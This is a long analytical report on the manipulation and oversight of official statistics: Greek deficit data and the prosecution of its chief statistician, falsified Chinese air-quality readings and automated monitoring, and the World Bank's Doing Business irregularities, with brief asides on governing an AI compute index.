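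Without seeing the accounts, Eurostat could still test the totals by comparing the deficit with the change in the government's debts and assets. The two should roughly match, because a government that runs a deficit of €10 billion has to borrow about that much or sell something. For 2007, the two Greek figures differed by 0.6% of GDP, and Eurostat expressed a reservation. A gap like this can show that something is missing, but not what it is or who left it out.

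After the 2004 revisions, the Commission asked the member states for stronger powers, including regular in-depth visits to every country and a general right to the information it requested. The regulation that the governments adopted in 2005 allowed such visits only where Eurostat saw substantial risks, and limited them to statistical matters. The governments that set these limits could all expect Eurostat to examine their own figures one day.

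The Commission had also taken legal action against Greece in 2004. It closed the case in 2007, once Greece had dealt with the specific complaints, but later acknowledged that closing it hadn't meant the figures were sound. A reservation carried no penalty of its own, so a government could accept one for six months and promise to improve.

Because Eurostat is part of the Commission, the Commission had an interest in blaming Eurostat's lack of powers when it wrote the 2010 report. But it conceded that accepting the April 2009 figures had been a mistake in hindsight, and that Eurostat in principle had the legal means to obtain documents and speak to the auditors of public accounts. It also thought that wider powers would have reduced the risk of false figures without removing it. The European Commission (2004) had already found weaknesses in Eurostat's own work.

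In 1996 Greek officials told Eurostat that the military kept important data on weapons spending secret, even from the people who compiled the deficit. In 2002 they said they had full information on weapons deliveries. Eurostat accepted this and considered the matter closed.

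## Greece after 2010: independence, audit powers and the prosecution of the chief statistician

Eurostat accepted Greece's answers about military spending partly because it had no clear right to check them against the government's own accounts. In 2010 the EU gave it that right, and Greece separated its statistics office from the finance ministry. The EU later added fines for false deficit data and stronger legal protection for chief statisticians. Greek deficit figures passed Eurostat's checks before the end of 2010. But Greek prosecutors then charged the statistician who had corrected them, and 15 years passed before the Supreme Court annulled his conviction.

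### A statistics office outside the ministry

In March 2010 the Greek parliament passed a law that replaced the National Statistical Service with Elstat, an authority that answers to parliament instead of the finance ministry. The head of Elstat could refuse orders from the ministry. When the ministry ordered the old service to raise its figure for hospital debts in 2009, the head of that service could only complain to Eurostat.

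The law gave Elstat a president and a board, and the division of power between them later became the subject of a criminal trial. The first president, the economist Andreas Georgiou, took up the post in August 2010 after a career at the IMF. Greece appointed him under international pressure, according to bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026).

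Independence alone couldn't make the data accurate, because Elstat still had to get its raw figures from ministries, hospitals and social security funds. Some of the worst false figures had come from the finance ministry's accounting office.

### The right to look behind the figures

EU Regulation 679/2010 of July 2010 dealt with that problem. It let both Eurostat and the national statistics offices examine the sources behind a published figure and how officials had compiled them, according to the European Commission's *on the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011). Eurostat can also check whether those sources cover every public body they should, because leaving out a hospital, for example, can lower the reported deficit just as a false figure can.

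The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, recorded Eurostat's account of the change. Eurostat had previously had access only to statistical information, but it could now see the accounts of government bodies and the detailed entries behind them. The regulation also made the officials who report the data accountable for them, whereas in Greece no senior official had needed to sign them. Eurostat said its new access rights, which people had called "audit-like powers", didn't make it a formal auditor.

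Had these rules applied in 2009, a visiting statistician could have caught the accounting office's false interest figure by asking for the debt division's own calculation, but she would still have needed a reason to ask.

The governments kept one of the limits they had set in 2005. Eurostat can make a "methodological" visit, its most thorough kind, only in exceptional cases where it has clearly identified serious problems with the data, and it must inform two committees that include national officials. Ordinary visits became more frequent. In 2010 Eurostat made several methodological visits to Greece and visited eleven other countries.

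It is debatable how much of this power was new. In March 2010 a Greek citizen complained to the Ombudsman that Eurostat should have audited the Greek figures for 2008 and 2009. He argued that since Eurostat could inspect a country's statistics, publish doubts about them and even change them, it must also have the power to audit them. Eurostat does sometimes overrule governments. In 2009 and 2010 it raised Britain's reported deficits by about 0.1% of GDP because it disagreed with how Britain had recorded the sale of mobile phone licences.

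In June 2011 the Ombudsman found no maladministration. He thought the Commission had made a plausible case that it lacked audit powers, since it had asked for them in 2005 and got them only in 2010, but he left the definitive answer to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission's own January 2010 report, on which he relied heavily, had conceded that Eurostat already had some legal means of checking. The regulation may therefore have served partly to settle whether Eurostat had the right to check, so that a finance ministry could no longer dispute it.

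### Fines for false data

Regulation 1173/2011, in force since December 2011, lets the Council, where national ministers sit, fine a euro country up to 0.2% of its GDP for misrepresenting its deficit or debt, on purpose or through serious negligence. The power came too late for the Greek figures of 1997 to 2009, and Greece never paid a fine for them.

The Council has used it against Spain and Austria, in both cases over a regional government's accounts and in both cases for serious negligence.

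| | Spain | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Valencia | Salzburg |
| What the national figures left out | Health spending | Debt from the region's financial dealings |
| Amount misreported | About €1.9 billion | About €1.2 billion |
| When Eurostat received the wrong data | 2012 | 2012 and 2013 |
| Date of the fine | July 2015 | May 2018 |
| Fine | €18.93 million | €26.82 million |
| Fine as a share of the amount misreported | 1% | 2.3% |

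In Valencia, the regional audit office had let health bills go unrecorded, much as hospital debts had gone unrecorded in Greece. Spain itself told Eurostat about the error in May 2012, about two months after sending the wrong data. It later challenged the fine before the Court of Justice and lost in 2017.

These penalties are small. Spain's fine came to about 40 cents per inhabitant, when the legal maximum would have been around €2 billion. The calculation starts at 5% of the misreported amount and is then adjusted for the circumstances, and the Council charged Spain a fifth of that, or 1%. A minister deciding whether to hide €2 billion before an election would hardly be deterred by a 1% charge three years later, possibly on a successor's budget.

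On the other hand, Spain had corrected its own error, and a heavy fine would discourage the next government from reporting its mistakes. The fine for deliberate fraud could be much larger, but nobody knows how much larger because the Council has never fined a country for it. The Council seems not to have imposed a third fine of any kind.

### Who decides the number

In 2015 the EU revised its general law on statistics. Under the revised law, the head of a national statistics office alone decides on methods and on the content and timing of releases. The European Statistics Code of Practice, a set of professional standards, already gave the head sole responsibility for these decisions, and the revision made this legally binding. The revised law also requires countries to have transparent rules for appointing and dismissing the head.

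By then Georgiou had been under criminal investigation for almost four years, partly for having acted on it.

### Evidence that the Greek figures became reliable

On 10 November 2010, after a methodological visit, Elstat sent Eurostat its revised figures for 2006 to 2009, including a 2009 deficit of 15.4% of GDP. Five days later Eurostat published them and withdrew the reservation it had attached to the Greek data in April. According to the European Commission, Eurostat concluded on 22 November that the figures were reliable enough for the deficit procedure and as good as those of other member states.

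Eurostat's approval doesn't prove that the later figures were right, because it had also approved the false figures of April 2009. But the later approval is stronger evidence, because it followed a year of visits to Greece, while the earlier one followed a few weeks of written questions whose answers turned out to be untrue.

The new figures didn't surprise investors much. *Fiscal data revisions*, a note for the Greek bank Eurobank (Hardouvelis and Monokroussos, 2010), described them on the day of publication as broadly in line with what markets expected. This is modest support at best, since newspapers had already reported the likely size of the revisions.

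Later events are more convincing. In 2017 a Commission spokeswoman expressed "full confidence" in Elstat's data for 2010 to 2015 and beyond, according to a report in Courthouse News. No later Eurostat reservation about Greece has come to light. Greek governments also kept the method, even though some of their leading politicians had accused Elstat of inflating the deficit. The Economist's *Significant figure* noted that both the government and Greece's creditors still accepted it after Georgiou's conviction became final in 2018, and Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, says it is in use today. A method that overstated deficits would have hurt those governments badly, because their lenders used it to set budget targets. They would have needed Eurostat's agreement to change it, but there is no sign that they tried.

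### The charges against Georgiou

Greek prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into Georgiou in September 2011, according to *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case* in Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association. The investigation led to two cases, one about whether he had inflated the 2009 deficit and one about how he had run Elstat. A colleague also sued him for slander.

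| Accusation | What the Greek courts did | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating the 2009 deficit | Appeals judges dropped the charge three times; the Supreme Court revived it after the first two | Cleared in February 2019 |
| Breach of duty | Acquitted in 2016, convicted in 2017, conviction upheld in 2018 | Conviction annulled in September 2026 |
| Slander, criminal case | Convicted in 2016 and again on appeal | Annulled by the Supreme Court |
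| Slander, civil case | Ordered to pay damages in 2017, upheld in 2021 | Annulled in May 2023; the colleague later dropped the suit |

The first charge was by far the most serious and could have brought a life sentence, according to The Economist. It never reached a full trial. Each time a council of appeals judges examined the file, it found no case to answer. Xeni Dimitriou, a Supreme Court prosecutor, asked the court to overturn the first decision in 2015, and it partly did so, as Tsiliopoulos reported in *Former ELSTAT chief to face charges for allegedly inflated 2009 deficit*. Dimitriou, by then chief prosecutor, challenged the second decision too, arguing among other things that the judges hadn't given adequate reasons (Tsiliopoulos, *Chief prosecutor seeks reversal of ruling acquitting former ELSTAT chief*). The Supreme Court sided with her in 2018. That September an appeals prosecutor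 recommended a felony trial for false certification, according to in.gr's *Third trial possible for former Hellenic Statistical Authority chief Georgiou* (2018).

A third council cleared Georgiou on 28 February 2019. The American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021) warned that prosecutors might try to reopen the case again, but they don't appear to have done so.

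Georgiou also faced slander cases over a press release he issued in 2014, which asked why he was being prosecuted for data that Eurostat fully accepted when Greek courts had never investigated the faulty statistics that came before. Xafa's *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT's Andreas Georgiou continues* recounts how Nikolaos Stromblos, an Elstat official and a key witness against him, sued. The courts found Georgiou liable for "simple slander". Under Greek law, even a true statement can be simple slander if it damages someone's honour, according to the American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021). The civil court ordered him to pay damages and to publish large parts of the judgment as a public apology.

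### The accusers' argument and the reply

Georgiou's accusers said he had inflated the 2009 deficit to push Greece into the bailout agreements, in which lenders demanded deep spending cuts. They put the damage at €171 billion, according to The Economist. In December 2014, shortly before he became prime minister, Alexis Tsipras of the left-wing party SYRIZA asked in a speech why Elstat had inflated the figure. Xafa, a former IMF official who supports Georgiou, says people in New Democracy, the main party of the right, also believed the figure had deepened austerity. She thinks both parties wanted to blame the lenders for a bankruptcy that Greek governments had caused.

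Georgiou's career at the IMF, one of the lenders, made the story easier to believe. He kept his IMF job for a few months after joining Elstat. When the Commission defended him in August 2016, Greek government sources said it wanted to "protect its man", according to Protothema's *EC blatant intervention over former ELSTAT head causes political turmoil in Greece* (2016).

The dates are a serious problem for the accusation. Greece agreed its first bailout in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took office. At the time of the bailout, the official deficit for 2009 was already 13.6% of GDP. Georgiou's revision added 1.8 points, or roughly €4 billion, and could have affected only later events, such as further cuts and the second bailout in 2012. The alleged damage is about 40 times as large as the revision.

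Eurostat answered that both the figures and the method followed European rules. One recurring dispute was which state-owned bodies belong in the government's accounts. Adding a loss-making company raises the deficit, so a suspicious reader may suspect that the figure was deliberately inflated. But Eurostat raised the same question about transport companies, broadcasters and hospitals on its visits that year, which also included countries such as France, Belgium and Finland.

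The Commission wasn't neutral, because it took part in the lending programme and false Greek figures had already embarrassed it. Its word alone wouldn't convince someone who believed the lenders had colluded, but collusion among the lenders can't explain why three councils of Greek judges found no case against the chief statistician.

### Convicted for not holding a vote

The breach of duty case concerned Georgiou's conduct, and his accusers were right about some of the facts. He had kept his IMF post for a time, and he had sent the revised figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of Elstat's board. In December 2016 a three-judge court acquitted him after a five-hour hearing, according to Greek Reporter's *Former ELSTAT Chief Georgiou Acquitted for Criminal Breach of Duty* (2016).

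A higher authority set that acquittal aside, and an appeals court tried Georgiou again. Protothema's *Prosecutor says Greece's former statistics boss is guilty* (2017) reported that the prosecutor stressed Georgiou's failure to consult his fellow board members. On 1 August 2017 the court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for failing to hold the vote. His lawyer said the court had cleared him of the serious charges, and compared the outcome to being accused of causing a fatal crash and convicted over an expired driving licence. The Supreme Court confirmed the conviction in June 2018.

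There is a case for a vote. Argentina's government took control of the price index by replacing one person, and a board whose members come from different places is harder to control. Elstat's own law had created such a board, and its members could reasonably ask what their role was.

A majority vote can't determine how large a deficit is. If the board had voted for 14%, Greece would have had to send Eurostat a figure that its chief statistician believed to be false. A vote would also have given anyone who wanted a lower figure a reason to pressure the board members. Under the code, one named person is solely responsible for the figure. A board could still usefully review the method in advance and publish any disagreement without having to approve the result.

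### Strasbourg and the annulment

Georgiou took his conviction to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled unanimously in March 2023 that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial. His case had depended on what the European code meant, and the Greek Supreme Court had declined, without explaining why, to ask the EU's Court of Justice to interpret it. The human rights court didn't decide whether he had been obliged to put the deficit figure to a board vote, and the figure's accuracy wasn't at issue.

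Greece challenged the ruling in June 2023 and withdrew the challenge in July, according to Amstat News (2023). Georgiou then asked for his case to be reopened. The Supreme Court did not agree until the summer of 2025, and the International Statistical Institute welcomed the decision that August (ISI, 2025). At the hearing on 19 September 2025, a deputy prosecutor of the Supreme Court said that the court that convicted Georgiou had misinterpreted the code. He proposed that the judges annul the conviction and end the prosecution without a new trial, as Xafa reported.

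A year later they annulled it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (14 September 2026). The same day, bankingnews.gr described the decision as an acquittal that ended the prosecution, though it seems to have drawn on the Italian article. No other case against Georgiou appears to be open.

### Accepted abroad, prosecuted at home

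For most of those 15 years, the Greek state used Georgiou's figures in its dealings with Europe while its prosecutors pursued him for producing them. No court ever found the figures false. Foreign colleagues helped to pay his legal costs, and 46 organisations and more than 1,100 people signed one statement supporting him, according to the American Statistical Association (2018), but this support couldn't stop the prosecutions.

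The reforms of 2010 to 2015 protected the figures much better than the person compiling them. Eurostat could inspect Greek accounts, and the Council could fine a government that lied, but neither had authority over Greek criminal courts. EU law set out who was responsible for the statistics, but national judges had to apply that rule. When they misapplied it, Georgiou needed almost five years to get a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights and over three more years to get his conviction annulled.

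This makes it personally safer for a chief statistician to leave a predecessor's false figure alone than to correct it. Georgiou complained in 2014 that nobody had investigated the people behind the earlier figures, and there is no sign that any of them went to prison for those figures.

The head of an office that compiled an AI efficiency index could face the same choice. If a predecessor had understated progress, correcting the series would immediately lower the compute threshold. Developers whose compute fell between the old and new thresholds would then have legal duties, and they would know to blame the head of the office. A law could require them to bring claims against the office instead, and protect its head from personal liability unless she had knowingly published something false.

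## China's city air-quality readings: false numbers at a threshold and the effect of automatic monitors

In the 2000s, more than a hundred Chinese cities reported an air-quality figure every day. Together they produced hundreds of thousands of figures, enough for economists to look for falsification by statistics alone, whereas Greece reported its deficit twice a year and investigators needed old e-mails to find out who had altered it. When China's central government later took control of the data from the cities, economists could also measure how far the cities had understated pollution.

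### The blue-sky day

From June 2000 China's environment ministry published a daily air pollution index for 86 cities, running from 0 to 500. It covered sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10, which is dust and soot in particles up to 10 micrometres across. A formula converted the concentration of each pollutant into an index value, and the highest of the three became the city's index for the day. On most polluted days that was PM10. For PM10 concentrations $C$ between 50 and 350 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), the index value $I$ was:

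$$I = 25 + \frac{C}{2}$$

A concentration of 150 µg/m³ gave an index of exactly 100. The government called any day at or below 100 a "blue-sky day". According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012), from 2003 a city needed blue-sky days for 80% of the year to qualify as a national "model city" for environmental protection, and from 2007 85%.

The count also entered the yearly scoring of cities' environmental work, in which air quality was worth up to 20 points. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the formula for 2006 to 2010, where $p$ is the share of blue-sky days:

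$$S = 20 \times \frac{p - 0.30}{0.55}$$

A city got no points if fewer than 30% of its days were blue-sky days, and the full 20 points if more than 85% were. Between those levels, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. Lowering a day's index from 101 to 100 earned that tenth, while lowering it from 300 to 110 earned nothing. Officials cared about these results because their promotions depended partly on them.

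The environmental bureaus that compiled the figures were part of the city governments, and the ministry couldn't check every number. A bureau could report a lower figure than it had measured. It could also leave out the worst hours, since the rules required only 12 hours of valid PM10 readings a day and staff could blame faulty equipment for the missing hours.

### Why a gap just above the line is suspicious

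If cities report their air quality honestly, the number of days at each index value should change gradually from one value to the next. Weather accounts for about 40% of the variation in PM10, so no city can control its air precisely enough to reach 100 rather than 101. If officials take a few points off the readings on days that narrowly miss the threshold of 100, the reports will show too few days just above 100 and too many at or just below it.

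Chen and colleagues found that in air-quality reports from 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009, the index was 99 on 1,367 city-days, 100 on 1,005 and 101 on only 509.

The count also rose from 1,408 days at an index of 50 to 2,034 at 51, but the formula could explain that rise without false readings. One index point covers 1 µg/m³ of PM10 below 50 and 2 µg/m³ above it, so more days fall into each point above 50. The PM10 formula doesn't change at 100, so it can't explain the drop there.

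A test devised by the economist Justin McCrary measures the size of such a gap. It fits one curve to the counts below the line and another to the counts above it, then compares the heights at which they reach the line, $f^-$ from below and $f^+$ from above:

$$\theta = \ln f^+ - \ln f^-$$

$\theta$ is about zero when there is no gap. Chen and colleagues found a $\theta$ of −0.78 for the whole sample, so days just above 100 were less than half as common as days just below.

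| Observations | $\theta$ | Frequency just above 100 as a share of frequency just below |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | −0.41 | 66% |
| 2003–2006 | −0.96 | 38% |
| 2007–2009 | −0.89 | 41% |
| Model cities, from the year before the award | −1.57 | 21% |
| All other observations | −0.54 | 59% |

The gap widened once the 80% rule came in, and it was widest in the cities that won the award. In the year of the award, a city that at the end of September still needed blue-sky days on 60% of the remaining days was 6.2 percentage points more likely to report PM10 just under the line than one that needed them on 10%. Ordinarily only 5.9% of days fell in that range. But the gap stayed just as wide after a city had won, even though no city seems ever to have lost the title, so the award can't have been the only motive.

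Cities could also have gained blue-sky days without falsifying readings, by closing factories when pollution was close to the threshold. Chen and colleagues checked this against satellite measurements of how much airborne particles dim sunlight and found no matching jump. Ghanem and Zhang add that factory closures could increase the number of days somewhere below the threshold but could not produce a sharp break exactly at it.

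Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential pollutant concentrations for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010 and tested each city for a suspicious gap in its readings at the blue-sky threshold. For PM10 they found one in 61 cities, 55% of those they could assess. Chance would have produced about six. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai wasn't. Almost all the gaps disappeared when they repeated the test at arbitrary values where officials had nothing to gain. For sulphur dioxide, which rarely kept a city from recording a blue-sky day, they found a gap in only 23% of cities.

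They also paired neighbouring cities in the same province and compared their index values on days with the same weather and visibility. In nine of the 13 pairs the values differed by more than chance would explain, mostly on clear days with little wind, when the view outside gave residents the least reason to doubt a good figure.

Ghanem and Zhang call this evidence suggestive but not proof. The gap test also misses some kinds of cheating. A city that subtracted 50 µg/m³ from every reading would shift the whole distribution and leave no gap. Similarly, the digit test on Argentina's inflation figures can't detect a rate that officials reduced by a constant proportion.

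The test would work less well on the training compute that AI developers report. Wind keeps a city from setting its pollution level exactly, but a developer can plan a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. A cluster of models there would be evidence that developers avoid the threshold, but not that they misreport their compute. There would also be far fewer models to test than the roughly 3,650 daily readings that Ghanem and Zhang had for a typical city.

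### Taking the data out of local hands

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings from its own monitor, and Steven Andrews, an American law graduate, compared them with the official figures. Dialogue Earth's *Battle of the blue skies* reports that city officials had rated the air good or excellent almost 80% of the time over two years, while by the embassy's data it was "hazardous" more often than good. The comparison overstates the dishonesty, because the embassy measured PM2.5, finer particles that the official index left out, and only at one site. But the embassy's readings made people doubt the official ones, and the government responded with stricter standards and a national network of automatic monitors.

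Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the introduction of this network to measure the earlier falsification. The instruments for PM10 stayed the same, but stations now sent their readings to the central government in real time, and the public could see them every hour. Software also raised an alert when readings from nearby stations were inconsistent. The government required 74 heavily polluted cities to join by 1 January 2013, another 116 by a year later, and the rest by November 2014.

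Switching a city to automatic monitors doesn't change its air, so if reported pollution jumped on the day of the switch, the earlier reports had been too low. Greenstone and colleagues compared reported pollution before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities, adjusting for weather and season. Reported PM10 rose by about 35 µg/m³, which is 35% of the average after the switch. The satellite measure and the readings at US consulates didn't change.

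The jump was largest in winter, when the air is worst, so it somewhat overstates the full-year effect. Compared with cities that hadn't yet switched, reported PM10 was 24% to 32% higher in the year after the switch. Greenstone and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate PM10 from satellite and weather data, and it estimated that true PM10 before the switch was about 29% above what the cities had reported.

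Cities could switch to automatic monitors before their deadline, and half of the first group did. A city that had been under-reporting pollution might have switched in a season when the air was getting cleaner, which would have masked the jump in reported PM10. The jump was indeed larger, 57 µg/m³, in the 84 cities that waited. The new system also required 20 hours of PM10 readings a day instead of 12, but Greenstone and colleagues found that this couldn't account for the rise. After the switch, days no longer clustered just under the official limits.

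The 35% is the combined effect of several changes the government made at once, so nobody can say how much was due to the direct transmission of data, its publication or the automatic checks. The government had also replaced the old index with a stricter one, which changed the threshold that officials wanted to stay under.

The rise of 35 µg/m³ is also too large to come only from days when the index was just over 100. It equals more than 17 index points, averaged over all days, including those when a city was well under 100. Officials must have lowered many readings by a wide margin, and the cheating revealed by the gap at 100 was a small part of the total.

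Greenstone and colleagues could examine 74 cities separately and found a statistically significant jump in only 33. In 12 the jump was more than 75 µg/m³. Poorer and more polluted cities understated more. This is compatible with Ghanem and Zhang's earlier finding of clearer gaps in richer cities, because their statistic measures how certain a gap is, not how much a city understated. A poor city that cut all its readings heavily might show hardly any gap.

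Residents had been making decisions based on the false figures. After the switch to automatic monitors, online searches for anti-haze masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. Greenstone and colleagues can't separate the effect of the corrected figures from the effect of people learning more about air pollution generally, because the government stepped up its efforts to inform the public at the same time.

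### Cheating after the switch

Officials who could no longer edit the readings could still tamper with the air reaching the monitors. In Xi'an, police arrested five environmental officials in October 2016 for stuffing cotton yarn into the monitors' pipes, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). When the readings became implausibly low, officials sometimes took the yarn out, then put it back when pollution rose. China's top court and prosecutor made such tampering a crime in December 2016.

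A year later, the city government of Shaoyang, in Hunan province, sent two trucks to spray water near two monitoring stations during a bout of smog, according to Caixin Global's *What Bad Air?* (2018). CGTN's *'Iced' building reveals bid to fabricate air quality data*, about a case in the city of Shizuishan, cites engineers' estimates that such spraying lowers PM10 by 20% and PM2.5 by 5%. SowetanLIVE's *China punishes officials for tampering with smog monitoring* (2018) reports that the ministry ruled that spraying a sampling point counts as interference even if the data do not change noticeably.

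Local governments outside China can also avoid bad readings. *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, a study of American monitors, found that one in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts.

Cleaning only the air around a monitor is legal and harder to object to than falsifying its readings. In *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used nationwide satellite data to show that after the switch to automatic monitors, pollution within 3 km of a monitor fell by 3.2% compared with unmonitored areas. The effect on whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero. They also found 121 documents from 72 cities that ordered measures near monitors, such as limits on traffic or coal. Cities that had previously falsified their data did more of this. The distortion is modest so far. *Selective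 siting or strategic cleaning* (2020), a Hong Kong thesis, attributes about 5% of the reported fall in PM2.5 from 2011 to 2017 to it.

Some under-reporting continued under the new system. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared hourly readings from government and US embassy monitors in five cities from 2015 to mid-2017. The government stations reported too little pollution more often than would be expected by chance, especially when the air was bad. This is compatible with the large improvement that Greenstone and colleagues measured, because a city can stop routinely lowering its figures but still interfere with them in the worst hours.

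### Capturing the company that runs the monitors

In 2016 the central government tried to end the interference by handing the stations to private companies. It chose six firms by tender, gave each a set of cities spread over several provinces, and paid them itself so that they wouldn't depend on the cities they monitored.

Cities then began to buy other things from the firms that ran their monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that the probability of a city giving its monitoring firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such contracts the monitors reported less pollution, but satellite readings didn't change. The effect appeared only in cities with leaders under 58, who were far enough from retirement to be promoted.

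Fisman and colleagues roughly calculate that collusion undid between 65% and 130% of what the reform had achieved in the cities that signed such contracts. That range is wide, satellite readings are less precise than those of ground monitors, and the study includes no direct evidence of a deal between a city and a firm. But the timing, the satellite data and the age pattern are hard to explain together without collusion. Cities also took less action against polluting companies within 15 km of a monitor, as one would expect if they no longer needed cleaner air to get better readings.

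The central government never barred the six firms from working for the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues suspect that a ban would have discouraged companies from bidding. Whoever runs an AI efficiency index would face the same difficulty if they hired outside firms to test models or check compute records, because firms with the skills to do this would probably also want work from the developers.

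## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking: manipulation inside an international custodian

China's air-monitoring firms won contracts from the cities whose air they measured. The World Bank was in a similar position with *Doing Business*, its annual ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. The Bank lends to many of the governments it ranked, sells them advice and depends on its member countries for capital. In 2020 it admitted irregularities in the data, later found to affect four countries, and in 2021 it ended the ranking.

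### From expert answers to a rank

Bank staff sent questionnaires about an imaginary company to lawyers, accountants, customs brokers and other experts in each country. For the tax questions, the company made ceramic flowerpots in the country's largest business city and had 60 employees. The company was the same everywhere, so the answers were comparable. In 2019 the ranking covered 190 countries and condensed about 490,000 data points into 41 indicators, according to an internal audit, the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). Some indicators were counts, such as the days needed to register a company, while others depended on judgement. For example, staff read a country's lending laws and awarded up to 12 points for the strength of legal rights.

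The indicators belonged to ten topics, such as getting electricity and paying taxes. A country's overall score, which decided its rank, was the average of its ten topic scores, each out of 100. Indicators within a topic often had equal weights. The Azerbaijani website azranking.az lists four indicators for paying taxes at 25% each, so ten extra points on one of them added only a quarter of a point to the overall score. But countries in the middle of the table were so close together that a change of less than a point could move one of them seven places.

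Governments had good reasons to watch their rank. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, estimates that the indicators informed about 64% of the Bank's country strategies between its 2010 and 2020 financial years, and 676 projects worth $15.5 billion. The outside economists Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) point out in their review, *Doing Business*, that the ranking also made front pages and came up in election campaigns, and that some countries reportedly changed minor technical rules just to move up.

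### Four corrected countries

In December 2020 the Bank published corrections to the 2018 edition (released in October 2017) and the 2020 edition (released in October 2019). *WB comes out with corrected Doing Business rankings* (Rao, 2020) lists the ranks.

| Country and edition | What staff had changed | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes | 78 | 85 |
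| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | An extra point for legal rights; less time to comply with value added tax | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | Less time to comply with value added tax | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | Three reforms not counted | 34 | 28 |

China's score was 65.3 and should have been 64.5. Azerbaijan's was 76.7 and should have been 78.5, according to Report.az's *World Bank*. The Saudi change raised the country one place in the main ranking but put it first, ahead of Jordan, on a separate list of the most improved economies.

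The Bank found no irregularities in other countries' data, but its managers had examined only five editions, and only the changes that staff made in each between circulating the draft inside the Bank and publishing it. Their review would have missed a figure that somebody had falsified before the draft circulated. The auditors checked the managers' review and the controls on the data, but it wasn't their job to check whether the indicators were accurate.

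### How China got its seven places back

The Bank's board hired the law firm WilmerHale in January 2021 to find out who had ordered the changes. The firm collected about five million documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021). It couldn't recover data from employees' phones, which the Bank wiped when people left or changed devices.

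From May 2017, senior Chinese officials complained to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that China's ranking of 78th didn't reflect its reforms. The Bank was then negotiating with its member countries for more capital. Its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, told the investigators that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the capital campaign had missed its goals.

On 16 October the ranking team approved the final report, with China in 85th place, and authorised printing. China had improved, but countries ranked near it had improved more. Over the next three days, according to Machen and colleagues, people at the Bank considered several ways to raise China's rank.

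Kim's aides asked the team to simulate China's score with Hong Kong's data included. Hong Kong had its own entry, in 5th place, and adding it would have lifted China to 70th. Georgieva took over on 18 October and rejected this for political reasons. A member of the team suggested using only the better result of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average, and she asked for a simulation. But the new rule would have applied to every country with data from two cities, so it would have raised some of China's competitors too. The director responsible for the report then recommended going back to "Plan A", publishing the real numbers with an explanation.

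The investigators found that Georgieva instead brought in her adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of the ranking. He and the team's leaders looked for changes that they could defend and that would do the "least damage" to other countries' data, and they found three. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, for which staff had not given full points. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had the same law, so the team could give China more credit without changing other countries' data. The three changes added almost a point to China's score and put it back in 78th place.

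Changing one country's inputs is a less conspicuous way to manipulate a ranking than changing its method, since a new method applies to everyone and other countries may notice. This is especially true where the published rules leave room for judgement. An AI efficiency index would require many such judgements, such as whether a model's extra training on synthetic data counts towards its compute, and a custodian could decide one differently for a single influential developer.

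### Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan

By 2019 Djankov was in charge of the report. Machen and colleagues found that he first looked for reasons to take Jordan off the top of the list of most improved economies, because the country was in economic and social difficulty and he thought its first place would look absurd. He sent an employee to check Jordan's reforms, who reported that the data were correct. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score until it passed Jordan. For consistency, it made the same tax adjustment for the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax system.

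Azerbaijan lost points because Djankov doubted its reported reforms. He suspected the government had influenced the local experts who answered the questionnaires, which is a danger for an index that relies on a handful of people per country. An internal check confirmed most of the reforms, but he ordered the team to leave out three of them. He also brought forward a planned change to the scoring of investor protection after learning it would hurt Azerbaijan. The Bank's managers later defended that change as technically sound but admitted it had come too late in the year and without enough consultation.

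No government seems to have asked for Azerbaijan's lower score. Machen and colleagues attribute it to Djankov's own beliefs, and several employees thought he personally disliked the country. He defended himself by citing an unwritten rule that allowed the team to hold back suspect reforms, but some colleagues had never heard of it as an established principle. Nobody could point to a written rule against the late scoring change either.

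### Why the staff went along

After circulating the drafts of the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions, the team made 112 changes to the data. The auditors found no record that managers outside the team had approved any of them. Nine changes, the irregularities that staff later reported, lacked a properly documented reason. Some of these nine had passed the team's own three-stage review. Eleven people, including analysts and IT support staff, could unlock a country's data after that review, and the system neither alerted managers nor kept a record when they did.

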